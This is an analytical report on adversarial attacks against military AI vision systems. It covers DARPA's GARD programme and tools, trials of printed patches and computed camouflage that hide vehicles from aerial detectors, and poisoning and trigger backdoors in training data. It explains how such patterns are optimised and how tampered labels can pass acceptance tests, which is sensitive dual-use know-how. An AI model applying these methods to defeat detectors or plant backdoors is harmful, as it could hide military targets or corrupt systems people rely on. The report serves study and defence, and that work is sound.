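To prepare for attempts to deceive its models, a force has to work out what an opponent could learn about them. An unclassified briefing published by CSIAC (2022), a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity, lists ways an opponent could gain each level of access. For a white-box attack, they might break into the code, reconstruct it from the finished program, or identify the open-source parts the developers used. For a black-box attack, they might use a remote service or a captured device whose memory they cannot read. With no access, they would have to predict how the force conducts surveillance and guess what kind of AI it uses.

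Capture matters most for drones, because an army that recovers one intact can show its camera as many test images as it likes. Locking the drone's memory protects the model's weights but does not prevent a black-box attack.

CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) states that adversaries will adapt to a system's weaknesses and gives this as one reason to keep monitoring systems in use. Tests before purchase can't cover a pattern that an opponent has not yet invented.

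### Defeating an opponent's vision systems

The same experiment can help people who attack a detector and people who defend it. A researcher computes a pattern that lowers the detector's score, prints it, films a vehicle carrying it and counts the missed detections. The owner can use the count to decide whether to retrain the detector or have analysts search more footage, and someone who wants to hide vehicles from a similar detector can use it to decide whether the pattern is worth printing.

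A defender can test attacks on its own model, while an attacker usually has to develop them on another model and rely on them transferring to the target. But if both armies have fine-tuned the same public model, an attack that works on one version may work on the other. A force that discovers such an attack has to decide whether to publish it. Publishing helps everyone repair their detectors, including the opponent, while secrecy keeps the attack available as a weapon but slows the repair of friendly systems outside the small group that knows about it.

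DARPA limited the offensive value of GARD by requiring researchers to use published attacks and forbidding them to develop new ones. GARD's tools still make known attacks easier to use. *Trusted-AI*, by the Linux Foundation's AI body (LF AI Foundation), describes the main tool as meant for "Red and Blue Teams", the attackers and defenders in a security exercise.

The American documents on GARD do not list defeating an opponent's detectors as an aim. The nearest statement is Turek's that DARPA's mission is to "prevent and create strategic surprise", which covers everything the agency does. This omission is weak evidence about what the United States does in secret, since a working attack on a foreign targeting system would lose much of its value if it were published.

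Other researchers have been more open, usually describing their work as camouflage. In 2020 a group at TNO, a Dutch research institute that works for the defence ministry among others, published a study of printed patches for hiding large military assets such as aircraft from detectors used in aerial surveillance. The patches are meant to protect one's own aircraft by defeating someone else's software.

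### GARD's objection to narrow defences

DARPA issued the call for GARD proposals on 12 February 2019. By then researchers had published dozens of attacks and defences, and DARPA believed the attackers were winning. Each defence was designed to stop a particular attack, and a modified attack soon got past it. The agency therefore wanted defences against whole classes of attack and a theory of why models are vulnerable, and it refused to fund research that dealt only with defences against specific attacks.

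DARPA saw promise in adversarial training, which adds images altered by an attack, with their correct labels, to the training examples. This method can resist any attack that stays within a fixed limit on the size of the change, but the protection depends on how size is measured. A model trained to withstand tiny changes to every pixel may still fail when a sticker completely changes a small group of pixels. Adversarial training was also slow.

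DARPA planned the programme to last 48 months in three phases. Teams had to work on images and on their choice of video, audio or both. The simulated attacker gained resources over the phases, starting with black-box attacks and moving on to white-box ones. Each phase included at least one test with physical objects. DARPA also asked for tests of attacks by someone with no access to the model, noting that hiding the model is not enough to stop them. A team that built defences could not also run the testbed, so that no team would evaluate its own work.

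DARPA defined success by comparing four accuracy figures for the same task. *N* is the accuracy without an attack, *P* the accuracy under attack with no defence, *B* the accuracy under attack with an existing defence, and *M* the accuracy under attack with the new defence.

share of lost accuracy recovered = (*M* − *P*) ÷ (*N* − *P*)

improvement over the existing defence = (*M* − *P*) ÷ (*B* − *P*)

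Suppose a model is right on 90% of images, an attack reduces this to 10%, and an existing defence raises it to 30%. DARPA's targets for images would then require the following.

| Phase | Length | Share recovered, above | Improvement, above | Accuracy under attack needed in this example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 0.3 | 1.3 | 36% |
| 2 | 18 months | 0.7 | 2 | 66% |
| 3 | 18 months | 0.95 | 3 | 86% |

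DARPA wanted attacks to have almost no effect on the defended model's accuracy by the end of the programme. Its final target for sound and video was a hundredfold improvement over existing defences. If an attack lowers accuracy by 80 points, even a perfect defence can recover only those 80 points, so it could be a hundred times better than the existing defence only if that defence recovered no more than 0.8 of a point. The target was therefore achievable only if existing defences for sound and video barely worked.

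All these ratios also depend on the attack. A weak attack leaves *P* near *N*, so a mediocre defence can close most of the gap. DARPA warned about this kind of gaming for a related measure. Turek called GARD's defences state of the art when he announced the transfer of its products, but DefenseScoop's report of his remarks contains no scores to compare with the targets.

Draper expected less than the word "guaranteeing" in the programme's name suggests. He told the Open Source Initiative that he did not think anyone could devise a single defence that would stay perfect forever, and that making a model more robust makes it somewhat less accurate. He said cryptographers can calculate how much security a longer key adds, but AI researchers had no equivalent calculation, and practice was ahead of theory.

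### The research teams and their open tools

Draper put the number of partners at about 15. Universities developed most of the algorithms, and companies did most of the work on testing. Intel led one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology in what Intel called a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. The team's first task was to improve object detection by checking coherence in space, time and meaning. For example, an object identified as a bus in one video frame but as a tank in the frames before and after should arouse suspicion.

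In December 2021 DARPA released four products to the public. DARPA (2021) describes them as follows:

- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a software library of attacks and defences for people who build models. It covers evasion, poisoning, model extraction and attacks on the privacy of training data.
- Armory is a testbed for people who evaluate models. It runs attacks, many of them from ART, against a defended model under repeatable conditions.
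- APRICOT is a dataset for testing object detectors against physical adversarial patches.
- A self-study collection from Google Research contains defences that are known to be broken, so that researchers can practise finding the faults.

ART predates GARD. IBM started it and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, as IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* explains, and GARD paid to extend it. An evaluation with the current version of Armory tests the model on ordinary images, then on images altered by an attack, and then on altered images with a defence switched on. At each stage the software calculates figures such as precision, recall and average precision. A tester can thus see how much a defence helps under attack, and can also run it on ordinary images to see how much it worsens the model's performance on them.

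Draper justified the openness by comparing it to cryptography, where public attempts to break ciphers have made them better. The comparison works well for test methods and less well for models. A good cipher remains secure when everyone knows the algorithm, because only the key is secret and the user can change it. Publishing a detector's weights gives an attacker everything needed for a white-box attack, and replacing the weights means training a new model.

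### What became of GARD's products

Much of the work had begun before Turek announced in March 2024 that DARPA had provided some of the tools to CDAO. CDAO runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which supplies software for testing AI models. In 2023 Two Six, the company behind Armory, copied the GARD version of Armory and started to rewrite it for JATIC. According to Two Six Labs' *Armory open-source strategy*, the company kept the new version on a closed server at first because CDAO had not settled its policy on open source. The company then proposed making a public version the authoritative copy, with JATIC's private planning notes on the closed server.

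DARPA's funding for GARD ended as planned. The Pentagon requested $10 million for fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. Draper had hoped that an international community would continue work on the tools, led by IBM for ART and Two Six for Armory, but the two tools have fared differently.

IBM and JATIC built HEART, a military version of ART, from the parts most relevant to defence uses such as drones and surveillance. JATIC's *Introduction to HEART* describes it as ready for operational use by test engineers. ART itself had a serious security flaw in 2026. In versions up to 1.20.1, one component could run an attacker's code when it loaded a tampered model file, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-31229*. This is a concern because people use ART to examine models made by others. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31229* (2026) listed no corrected version when the company updated its entry in July.

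Armory continued as armory-library, but with little outside use. Two Six last changed the GARD version in January 2024. The index page Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library* credits the successor to DARPA and US Army funding, and shows 61 downloads in a month from the main public library of Python software and three contributors in a year. As of September 2025, the last recorded change was in July of that year. These counts leave out anyone who got the software through JATIC's own server, so they reflect public use better than military use. The successor handled evasion attacks, but poisoning, which GARD had also set out to cover, was still a planned feature.

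The 2024 CDAO slides list both ART and Armory among JATIC's tools and state that JATIC's first focus is image classification and object detection, so GARD's work reached people who test military vision models. The documents on the transfer do not identify a fielded system that uses a GARD defence. The evidence that GARD supplied test tools is therefore much better than the evidence that it led to a working defence.

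In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. The department said existing programmes would continue. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) mentions Maven Smart System and a data platform but not JATIC. The office's testing page still listed JATIC in July.

### Other funders

A US defence and intelligence working group concluded in *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2020) that DARPA and IARPA, the research agency of the intelligence services, were leading the field within government. IARPA's best-known programme in this area is TrojAI, which looks for hidden triggers in models. DARPA has also funded work on failures that involve no opponent. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) mentions its CAML programme, on models that can judge their own competence, and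 SAIL-ON, on systems that meet situations unlike their training. DARPA's later programme SABER has AI red teams attack military systems. The Army holds the JATIC contract with Two Six. The National Academies studied AI testing in the Air Force, and the study's chapter *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) treats adversarial attacks as a realistic threat to systems in use.

GARD's published budget was small compared with the rest of DARPA's AI spending. The agency said in 2024 that it had invested more than $2 billion since 2018 through its AI Next campaign, and the president requested $310 million for the campaign's successor in fiscal 2025.

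Spending on comparable work abroad is harder to isolate. The British government launched a Laboratory for AI Security Research in 2024 with £8.22 million of initial funding, but the laboratory covers AI security in general. The clearest Dutch example is TNO's work on aircraft. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group has worked with universities on a related problem, attacks against learning systems that defend computer networks. NATO's Science and Technology Organization mainly brings national researchers together in working groups, which the member states pay for. Researchers at China's Academy of Military Science have published computed patterns that cover a whole car. Published papers can show that a country works on the subject, but they are a poor guide to how much it spends.

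### Published and classified work

American policy on publishing defence-funded research depends on whether the work is fundamental, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. DARPA expected GARD to qualify and planned no limits on publication. But it reserved the right to require permission first if a project was likely to reveal the performance of military systems, or manufacturing methods that are unique and critical to defence.

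This rule divides the subject roughly by target. A method for attacking or defending a civilian detector can appear in a journal with its code. A particular military detector's score under that attack would normally stay restricted, because it shows how a weapon or surveillance system performs. Some material is not secret but has a limited audience. JATIC, for instance, opened its server to people with a military, government or government-funded laboratory email address. In early 2022 Draper also mentioned, without naming it, a related programme that would deal more specifically with the military.

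Outside researchers know much more about the methods than about the results that matter most to a commander. Published trials in which a pattern hid a vehicle usually used a detector that anyone can download. They don't establish whether Maven's models or a drone's guidance software would fail in the same way, and the people who have measured this have good reasons not to publish their results.

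## Computed patterns and camouflage, and what trials measured

The evasion attack in the toy example changed the pixels of an image directly. An army hiding a vehicle can't change the pixels in an opponent's camera, only the vehicle or the ground around it. The change has to work despite the effects of printing, distance, weather and the camera. Researchers try to allow for these effects when they compute a pattern, and several trials have measured how well the patterns still work.

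### From a search over pixels to a printed pattern

Researchers compute a physical pattern with the same kind of search used in a digital attack, but they simulate the camera. A program places the pattern on a picture of a vehicle, runs the detector and records the score. It then changes the colour of each small cell slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats the process with a new picture.

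The pictures have to differ from one another. A pattern fitted to a single photograph can exploit the exact angle and light of that photograph and fail as soon as the camera moves. The program therefore draws new conditions for each round, such as distance, viewing angle and brightness. Let *P* be the pattern, *c* one set of conditions, *R*(*P*, *c*) the picture of the vehicle carrying the pattern under those conditions, and *s* the detector's score for the vehicle. The aim is to find the *P* that

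minimises (average over *c* of *s*(*R*(*P*, *c*))) + *λ*₁*N*(*P*) + *λ*₂*V*(*P*)

The formula is the detector's average score over all simulated conditions, plus a penalty *N* for colours a printer cannot reproduce and a penalty *V* for abrupt changes between neighbouring cells. *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the weight of each penalty. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) used a formula of this form against a detector for cars seen from above.

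Researchers usually calculate the colour penalty from a standard list of printable colours. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured their own printer instead. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found that the printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than the colours they had requested.

The smoothness penalty matters because a distant camera cannot record fine detail. Shrestha and colleagues designed a 2 m wide roof decal for images in which each pixel covers 5.6 cm. The decal is about 36 pixels wide in such an image, however finely it is printed. But too much smoothing weakens the pattern. In one of Woo and Lee's comparisons, a pattern computed with no smoothness penalty reduced the detector's score by 33%, the best pattern reduced it by 81%, and an almost uniform one reduced it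 by 47%.

### Patches, patterns beside a vehicle and whole-vehicle camouflage

An adversarial patch covers a limited area, usually a flat one such as a roof. It is easy to print and replace, but it can work only from angles that give the camera a good view of that surface.

A pattern can also lie on the ground beside the vehicle. This can work because detectors respond to the surroundings as well as the vehicle, just as Shaya's radar models could often identify a vehicle from the ground around it. But the crew has to position the pattern correctly, and it is useless once the vehicle drives away.

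Adversarial camouflage covers much or all of a vehicle and is meant to work from many angles. Computing the pattern usually requires a three-dimensional model of the vehicle, so that the program can calculate how each part of the pattern looks from each direction. Someone then has to apply the pattern to curved panels, doors and wheels.

Many computed patterns are conspicuous to people. This is a serious drawback if a person watches the footage, but a smaller one if analysts look only at what the software flags, as they may when using Maven to save time.

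### Early trials from the air

Researchers have tested such patterns against aerial detectors. In 2020 the Dutch group at TNO studied how to hide large objects such as aircraft. According to Shrestha and colleagues, the group found that its patches became less effective as the camera moved further away. In 2022 Du and colleagues in Adelaide published trials with printed patterns on and near real cars, and reported that attacks designed on a computer also worked on the street. Hartnett and colleagues also tested printed patches against overhead detectors, but found the attack much harder than in earlier settings and suggested that the real threat might be lower than others had thought.

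The disagreement is about how much effectiveness a pattern loses when it is printed. Tests on edited photographs skip that step entirely, rendered scenes simulate part of it, and only tests that put printed patterns in front of a real camera include all of it.

### Tests on edited photographs

Woo and Lee attacked YOLOv3, an older, publicly available detector, after training it first on everyday photographs and then on overhead pictures of cars. They had full access to the model. They pasted computed patterns into aerial pictures of a side street, placing them on the car's roof, in strips around three sides of the car, or in strips on its left and right only. They also tested random patterns of the same size, a control that many studies lack.

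| Position of pattern | Average precision, no pattern | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 56.2% | 20.0% | 6.0% |
| Strips on three sides | 56.2% | 27.3% | 7.5% |
| Strips on left and right | 56.2% | 39.7% | 10.9% |

The computed patterns nearly eliminated the detector's performance. Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the computed patterns rather than to the presence of a patch. Their figures support this for the strips on the left and right, where random patterns caused only about a third of the loss. On the roof, however, a random pattern accounted for 36 of the 50 points lost, which suggests that the presence of a patch caused most of the loss there.

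Their finding about weather also depends on the measure. They computed some patterns with simulated rain, fog and snow and concluded that this did not help and might even weaken the attack. These patterns did remove a smaller share of the detector's score, but they lowered average precision further in every arrangement, for example to 4.1% instead of 6.0% for the roof. Average precision seems the better guide for an attacker who cares more about missed cars than about lower scores.

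Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, tried to make camouflage that fools detectors and also looks natural to people. The US Army Research Laboratory funded the work, and two of its researchers took part. The team trained an image generator to repaint a vehicle in a photograph while keeping its shape. One version copies the colours and textures immediately around the vehicle, while the other copies something common in that type of scene, such as grass beside a highway, so that a moving vehicle would not need new paint at every stop. The training rewards both a good match and a low detector score.

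The team tested the method on 728 aerial photographs from New Zealand and 400 ordinary photographs from COCO. They also trained a version that only matched the vehicle to its surroundings, without trying to lower the detector's score. The table gives average precision on the aerial photographs for Faster R-CNN, a detector that has been common for years, and ViTDet, which has a newer design.

| Detector and model for the paint | Unaltered | Matching only | Matching and attack |
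|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, surroundings | 98.3% | 92.4% | 18.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, object from scene | 98.3% | 77.2% | 27.5% |
| ViTDet, surroundings | 97.8% | 85.2% | 13.7% |
| ViTDet, object from scene | 97.8% | 52.9% | 11.1% |

Plain matching lowered average precision, in one case by nearly half, but the attack caused most of the drop. The camouflage also worked against detectors that the team had not used to compute it. Camouflage computed against Faster R-CNN reduced YOLOv8's average precision from 95.4% to 19.3% on the aerial photographs.

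These figures probably overstate what paint could achieve, because the software repainted the vehicle for each photograph, whereas a real vehicle has one coat of paint for every view. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model three-dimensional shape, materials or changes of viewpoint. The evidence that people would miss the vehicles is also weak. Participants preferred the method's results to those of two rivals in 53% of cases when the reference was the surroundings and 85% when it was an object from the scene. However, they were asked which result best matched the reference area and did not have to find a vehicle they did not know was there.

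### Decals in a rendered city

Shrestha and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by fitting a pattern to a single picture. They took 24 rendered views of vehicles from nearly overhead and computed a separate decal for each one. Every decal succeeded, even when limited to printable colours and a realistic design. A single printable decal computed for all the vehicles and views succeeded in 10 of the 24, and one with no restriction on colour or detail succeeded in 14. Requiring one decal to work across all the views therefore reduced success more than restricting its colour and detail did.

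That test targeted a segmentation model, which labels every pixel as vehicle or something else instead of drawing boxes. The researchers counted a success when the model located the vehicle in the unaltered picture but not in the picture with the decal. Their main experiment covered seven segmentation models and four detectors, using a city rendered by a game engine. They computed the decals on seven vehicles and tested them on three others, a box truck and two pickups. The 2,534 test views were from heights of 19 to 63 m, at angles from directly overhead to 70 degrees off vertical. The decal measured 2 m across, used colours their printer could produce and had to stay close to an ordinary design.

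The researchers also put the original design, with no attack computed into it, on the same vehicles as a control. The worst affected segmentation model lost 77% of the vehicles with the attack and 17% with the control. On the other five segmentation models trained for this task, the attack added between 2 and 18 percentage points. It added almost nothing on the four detectors. Even RetinaNet, to which the researchers had full access, lost only 5.1% with the attack and 3.4% with the control. About two thirds or more of the apparent success on three of the detectors, and more than a third on Faster R-CNN, came from putting any object of that size on the vehicle. A study that reported only the raw rate would attribute all of that success to the attack.

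The effect also faded quickly with height. The figures below are for a segmentation model the researchers had full access to, and only for views from nearly overhead.

| Height of the camera | Views in which the model found the unaltered vehicle | Vehicles lost with the decal |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 68 | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 55 | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 60 | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 55 | 4% |

Viewing angle mattered as much as height. Over all heights, the decal hid 29% of vehicles when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical, 4% at 40 to 50 degrees and none beyond 60 degrees. A roof takes up little of the picture when seen from the side. The decal probably hid fewer vehicles from greater heights because the camera recorded fewer pixels of it. A drone flying much higher with a longer lens could record as many pixels, so a height limit found with one camera does not apply to another.

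Printable colours did not always weaken the attack. Shrestha and colleagues compared decals computed with their printer's real colours to decals computed with an even spread of screen colours, repeating each three times. The printer's colours worked better against three segmentation models and worse against two detectors and a segmentation model that takes its target from a text description. The researchers suspected that a duller and smaller set of colours made the search for a pattern easier, but tests of 11 further decals contradicted that explanation, and they left the cause open.

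The tests used only three vehicles in one kind of weather, so the exact rates are uncertain. The decline with height and angle is easier to trust because it follows from geometry.

### Camouflage for many angles

Camouflage over a whole vehicle should cope better with changes of angle, because some of it is always in view. But the formula averages scores across directions, so it can favor a pattern that is easy to detect from one of them. Suppose pattern A scores 0.1 from nine directions and 0.9 from a tenth, while pattern B scores 0.25 from all ten. The search prefers A because its average is lower, 0.18 against 0.25. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, however, a detector will find A from one direction and B from none, so an aircraft that circles the vehicle would find A.

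Lou, Liang and colleagues (*R-PGA*, 2026) found this weakness in three earlier methods, which tended to fail at similar angles. Their program tracks how well the detector performs under each combination of angle, distance and light, and trains the pattern most on the combinations where it does worst. They show mathematically that this approximates a search for the pattern with the lowest worst-case score.

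They also improved the simulation. Their software reconstructs a particular car from photographs as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs and separates the colour of the surface from the light falling on it. It can then show the same paint in sun, shade or dusk. Earlier simulations often used simplified car models and lighting, which may be one reason the patterns designed with them performed worse outdoors.

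The team tested the camouflage on 4,320 rendered images, with six kinds of light and weather, distances of 5 to 20 m and views from all round the car. Average precision for YOLOv3, the detector used to compute the camouflage, fell from 52.5% with the original car to 2.3%. The baseline was low because the images included darkness, fog and awkward angles. For five other detectors, not used in the computation, average precision fell from between 57% and 74% to between 2% and 25%. It fell much less for two larger and more recent models, from 89.9% to 74.2% for DINO and from 93.9% to 67.5% for GLIP.

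The gap between the groups of detectors matters to an army that doesn't know which detector its opponent uses. YOLOv3 and the five others were all trained on the same public dataset, COCO, which probably helped the attack transfer. A larger detector, or one trained on different data, may not share their weaknesses.

### Printed patterns on scale models

Scale models make physical tests cheap. They work because a photograph does not record absolute size. An object of length *L* at distance *d* has a length in the image of

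*f* × *L* ÷ *d*

where *f* is the focal length of the camera, measured in pixels. If a researcher makes both the object and its distance 24 times smaller, the image of the object keeps the same size. The model does not reproduce haze, vibration or the surface of a full-size vehicle.

Lou and colleagues printed their camouflage as stickers for a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5 and took about 1,200 photographs of it in strong, normal and low light. The stickers reduced YOLOv3's average precision from 91.3% to 28.4%. Average precision was lowest in normal light, at 18.5%, and highest in low light, at 36.4%. With stickers from five earlier methods, it was between 33% and 83%, compared with 11% to 35% for the same methods on the rendered images.

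The new camouflage was also less effective when printed. The detector's average precision fell to about 4% of its original value on rendered images, but only to about 31% on photographs of the model. The photographs and renderings covered different angles and light, so printing may not explain all of the difference. The camera was 20 to 50 cm from the model, equivalent to roughly 5 to 12 m from a real car. That is much more like the view from another car, or from an attack drone just before impact, than the view from a surveillance aircraft. The researchers tested the printed camouflage only against YOLOv3, so its transfer to other detectors has been shown only in renderings.

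Shrestha and colleagues printed their decal for two die-cast vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without it from the same position. They took 24 pairs of photographs, of which 21 corresponded to heights within the simulated range. The detector, RetinaNet, found the vehicle in all 21 of these pairs, both with and without the decal. In the three closer pairs, which they excluded, the detector found the vehicle without the decal twice, and the decal hid it in one of those two cases.

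Even after 21 failures, the decal might still work sometimes. If its true success rate were *p*, the chance of 21 straight failures would be (1 − *p*)²¹. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is 13.3%, so the researchers give 13.3% as the upper bound. Their simulation had predicted 12.1% for views from nearly overhead, just inside the bound, so the test cannot show whether the decal lost its effect in printing or had little effect to begin with.

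Even that bound may be too tight, because the calculation treats the 21 pairs as independent, although they came from only seven camera positions. Applied to the seven positions, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 35%. The researchers used positions as the unit when they analysed changes in the detector's score, but not for this bound.

Fang and colleagues 3D-printed models of vehicles and scenes, projected the computed camouflage onto them and photographed the result with a smartphone. They report a clear drop in the detector's confidence. Projection is a convenient substitute for paint, but it adds light to a surface, whereas paint only reflects existing light. Bright sun could wash out contrasts that a projector produces easily indoors.

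### Full-size cars

Woo and Lee report scores from physical tests on three full-size cars, one grey, one white and one blue. A camera filmed a side street from a height of about 40 m, yielding 5,225 video frames, and a drone filmed a car park from about 60 m, yielding 2,126. The footage includes sun and shade, and parked and moving cars. The patterns were on coated paper, laid on the roof or in strips round the car.

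The measure for the films is the detector's average score with the pattern divided by its average score without it. The table converts this ratio into the share of the score that the pattern removed, for a rough comparison with the edited photographs.

| Position of pattern | Edited photographs | Printed, street | Printed, car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 73% | 66–80% | 25–79% |
| Strips on three sides | 86% | 25–57% | not reported |
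| Strips on left and right | 67% | not reported | not reported |

On the street, the roof pattern lost little or none of its effect when printed, while the strips lost much of theirs. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, which small placement errors and changes of view disturb. A roof pattern moves with the car. In the car park, the roof pattern's effect ranged from strong to weak depending on the car and the light.

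Shrestha and colleagues cite the paper as evidence of a large gap between digital and physical results. The strips and one of the car-park results fit that claim, but the roof pattern on the street does not.

The source of the physical scores is unclear. The text describes the filming as the authors' own, but the table of results cites the 2022 Adelaide paper. The scores therefore probably come from the Adelaide trials, so the two papers should not be counted as independent confirmations. The printed patterns may also differ from those in the edited photographs, in which case the comparison above mixes a change of pattern with the effect of printing.

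Woo and Lee also don't report how many cars the detector missed in the films. If a car normally scores 0.9 and a pattern removes 70% of the score, 0.27 remains, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses the car. If the pattern removes 25%, about 0.68 remains and the detector finds the car. With these numbers, most of the roof results would mean a missed car in an average frame, but the weakest would not. Woo and Lee report no results for a plain or random sheet on a real roof, so the films don't show how much of the effect came from the computed pattern. In the edited photographs, a random roof pattern removed 29% of the score.

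The roof pattern succeeded in a full-size trial and Shrestha and colleagues' decal failed on scale models, but both results could be correct because the conditions differed in ways that favour the full-size trial. Its sheet covered much of a car's roof and did not have to resemble an ordinary design, and the trial used a different detector. The different measures do not explain the contrast, because the decal hardly lowered the detector's score either. The average drop was 0.024, most of it from one camera position.

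### RAND's case that such attacks are impractical

RAND, an American research institute that does much work for the Pentagon, examined the military value of such attacks before the 2026 papers appeared. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon's systems than the academic literature implies, because an attacker needs to know a great deal about the model and many ways of delivering the attack would not work in the field. Ordinary concealment, with no computed pattern, is often cheaper, more practical and more effective.

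The newer results weaken the argument about knowledge, but only for some targets. In all four 2026 papers, the researchers had full access to at least one model while computing their patterns, but the camouflage of Lou and colleagues and of Fang and colleagues also transferred well to several detectors they had not used. An army that fine-tunes a popular public detector may therefore be exposed even if it keeps its own version secret. The modest effect on DINO and GLIP, however, shows that a good stand-in for one family of models can be a poor one for another.

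Zhang and colleagues' conclusion about the difficulty of delivery has held up better for surveillance from the air than for a drone in the last part of its attack. Strips on the ground worked on edited pictures but much less well in the films. The decal worked on 69% of vehicles in the lowest views but 4% in the highest, and it needed a camera almost overhead. A crew can't choose the height or direction from which an opponent's drone approaches. At close range, though, the camouflage on the model car worked well from all sides. Nobody in these trials tested a full-size vehicle fully covered in camouflage, and the cost of printing and fitting it is unknown.

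Surveillance also gives the defender many chances to detect a vehicle. If a pattern hides the vehicle in 90% of frames and the failures are independent, the chance that it hides the vehicle in all of 20 frames is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The real chance would be higher, because the view hardly changes between neighbouring frames and so their failures are not independent. It would fall again over several passes from different directions. An attacker therefore needs a much higher success rate per frame than a laboratory needs to report a striking result.

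Whether ordinary concealment is cheaper or better than a computed pattern remains largely untested. The 2026 papers do not compare computed patterns with a camouflage net, a tarpaulin or a shed, or report what either approach would cost a military unit. The closest evidence comes from control tests. On Woo and Lee's edited pictures, a random sheet on a roof produced more than half of the attack's effect, which supports Zhang and colleagues, since anyone can put a sheet on a roof. But in the tests by Fang and colleagues, matching the colour of the surroundings left the aerial detectors at 85% to 92%, and adding the attack brought them below 20%. Those tests also used edited images, with a new paint scheme for each one.

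A net or a shed roof hides a vehicle from human analysts and from any detector that uses visible light, including one the crew has never heard of. None of these averages reflects that advantage. A computed pattern is designed to fool a particular model or related ones, and an opponent can retrain the model. But a tank can drive and fire with a pattern on its roof, which is hard to do inside a shed. A unit might reasonably use nets while it waits and consider patterns only when it moves.

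### Infrared and radar images

Zhang and colleagues recommend combining images from different kinds of sensor to make attacks harder still. The printed patterns in these trials rely on colour in visible light. A heat-sensing camera measures infrared radiation, which depends mostly on a surface's temperature and how readily it emits heat. Radar measures reflected radio waves, which depend on an object's shape and material. Two inks of different colours at the same temperature may give nearly the same reading on either sensor, so a pattern that hides a car from an ordinary camera could leave its engine heat and radar reflection almost unchanged.

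That is a prediction from physics, because the 2026 papers contain no tests with infrared or radar images. Models for those images may still be vulnerable. Shaya's radar models could often identify a vehicle from the surrounding ground alone, which suggests that an attacker might mislead them by changing what stands beside it, but his experiments did not include a deliberate attempt to do so. To fool a system such as Maven, which combines several kinds of image, an attacker would have to prevent detection in every kind that covers the vehicle, or hope that the software discards a detection supported by only one.

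## Tampered training data, hidden triggers and stolen models

Computed patterns exploit mistakes that a model already makes. An opponent who can tamper with the training data can make the model learn chosen mistakes, and one who obtains a copy of the model can search it for mistakes without time pressure. Both attacks require access to files, suppliers or hardware that the owner is trying to protect.

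### From a tampered image store to a faulty model

Armed forces store labelled images and add to them as drones and satellites bring in new footage. Engineers periodically retrain the detector on whatever the store contains. Poisoning attacks exploit this routine by tampering with the training data.

Suppose a training set contains 20,000 labelled vehicles, including 200 launchers of one type, and someone with access relabels those 200 as trucks. The loss is calculated from the labels whether or not they are true, so retraining shifts the model's weights towards answering "truck" for these launchers.

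The new model then goes through its acceptance test. Suppose the test has 2,000 other vehicles, including 20 launchers, and the old model identified 95% of the 2,000 correctly. The poisoned model may be wrong on all 20 launchers and as good as before on the rest, which gives a score of 0.95 × 1,980 ÷ 2,000, or about 94%. A one-point drop is unlikely to stop a release. If the test images came from the same tampered store, the score would not drop at all, because the test would count "truck" as correct. The National Academies also warn that manipulated test data can leave some situations untested until the system is in use. Scoring each type of vehicle separately would expose the problem if someone had checked the test labels independently.

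Cruder poisoning, which lowers overall accuracy, is easier to catch with test images kept apart from the training data. More careful poisoning can escape people who inspect the images one by one. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of IARPA's TrojAI programme, describes work on image classifiers in which no single tampered image looked suspicious. It also cites an attack on a recommender system that altered only 1% of the training data, though that figure may not carry over to a military detector.

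### How a trigger stays hidden

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger is present. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but has learned to treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian. The trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, or users would notice the errors.

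To plant a backdoor through the training data, an attacker adds the trigger to some of the images and gives those images the wrong label. The toy model, which scores an image by a weighted sum, shows why this works. Let one extra input be 1 when the trigger is in view and 0 otherwise. In ordinary images it is always 0, so they have no effect on its weight. Only the tampered images do, and training pushes the weight down until those images get low scores. If the weight ends up at −3, a vehicle that normally scores 0.6 gets these results:

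- without the trigger, 0.6 − 3 × 0 = 0.6, a confidence of 65%
- with the trigger, 0.6 − 3 × 1 = −2.4, a confidence of 8%

In a deep network the association spreads over many weights, but the effect is similar. The model behaves much like an untampered one on images without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the tampering.

The National Academies call testing a model against all possible triggers intractable. A sticker of 10 by 10 cells in eight colours can take 8¹⁰⁰ forms, a 91-digit number, even at a fixed size and position. The Academies suggest making a model fail on purpose with a simulated backdoor, to check whether a separate monitoring system detects the failure.

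*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a study from the US Sandia National Laboratories, shows an early backdoor from 2017, in which a road-sign recognition model labelled a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carried a yellow square. The result resembles the evasion attacks on stop signs, but with a backdoor the attacker picks the mark first and trains the model to respond to it. The mark can therefore be plain and easy to reproduce, and should lose less detail when printed than a computed pattern does.

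### TrojAI's aim and its sealed tests

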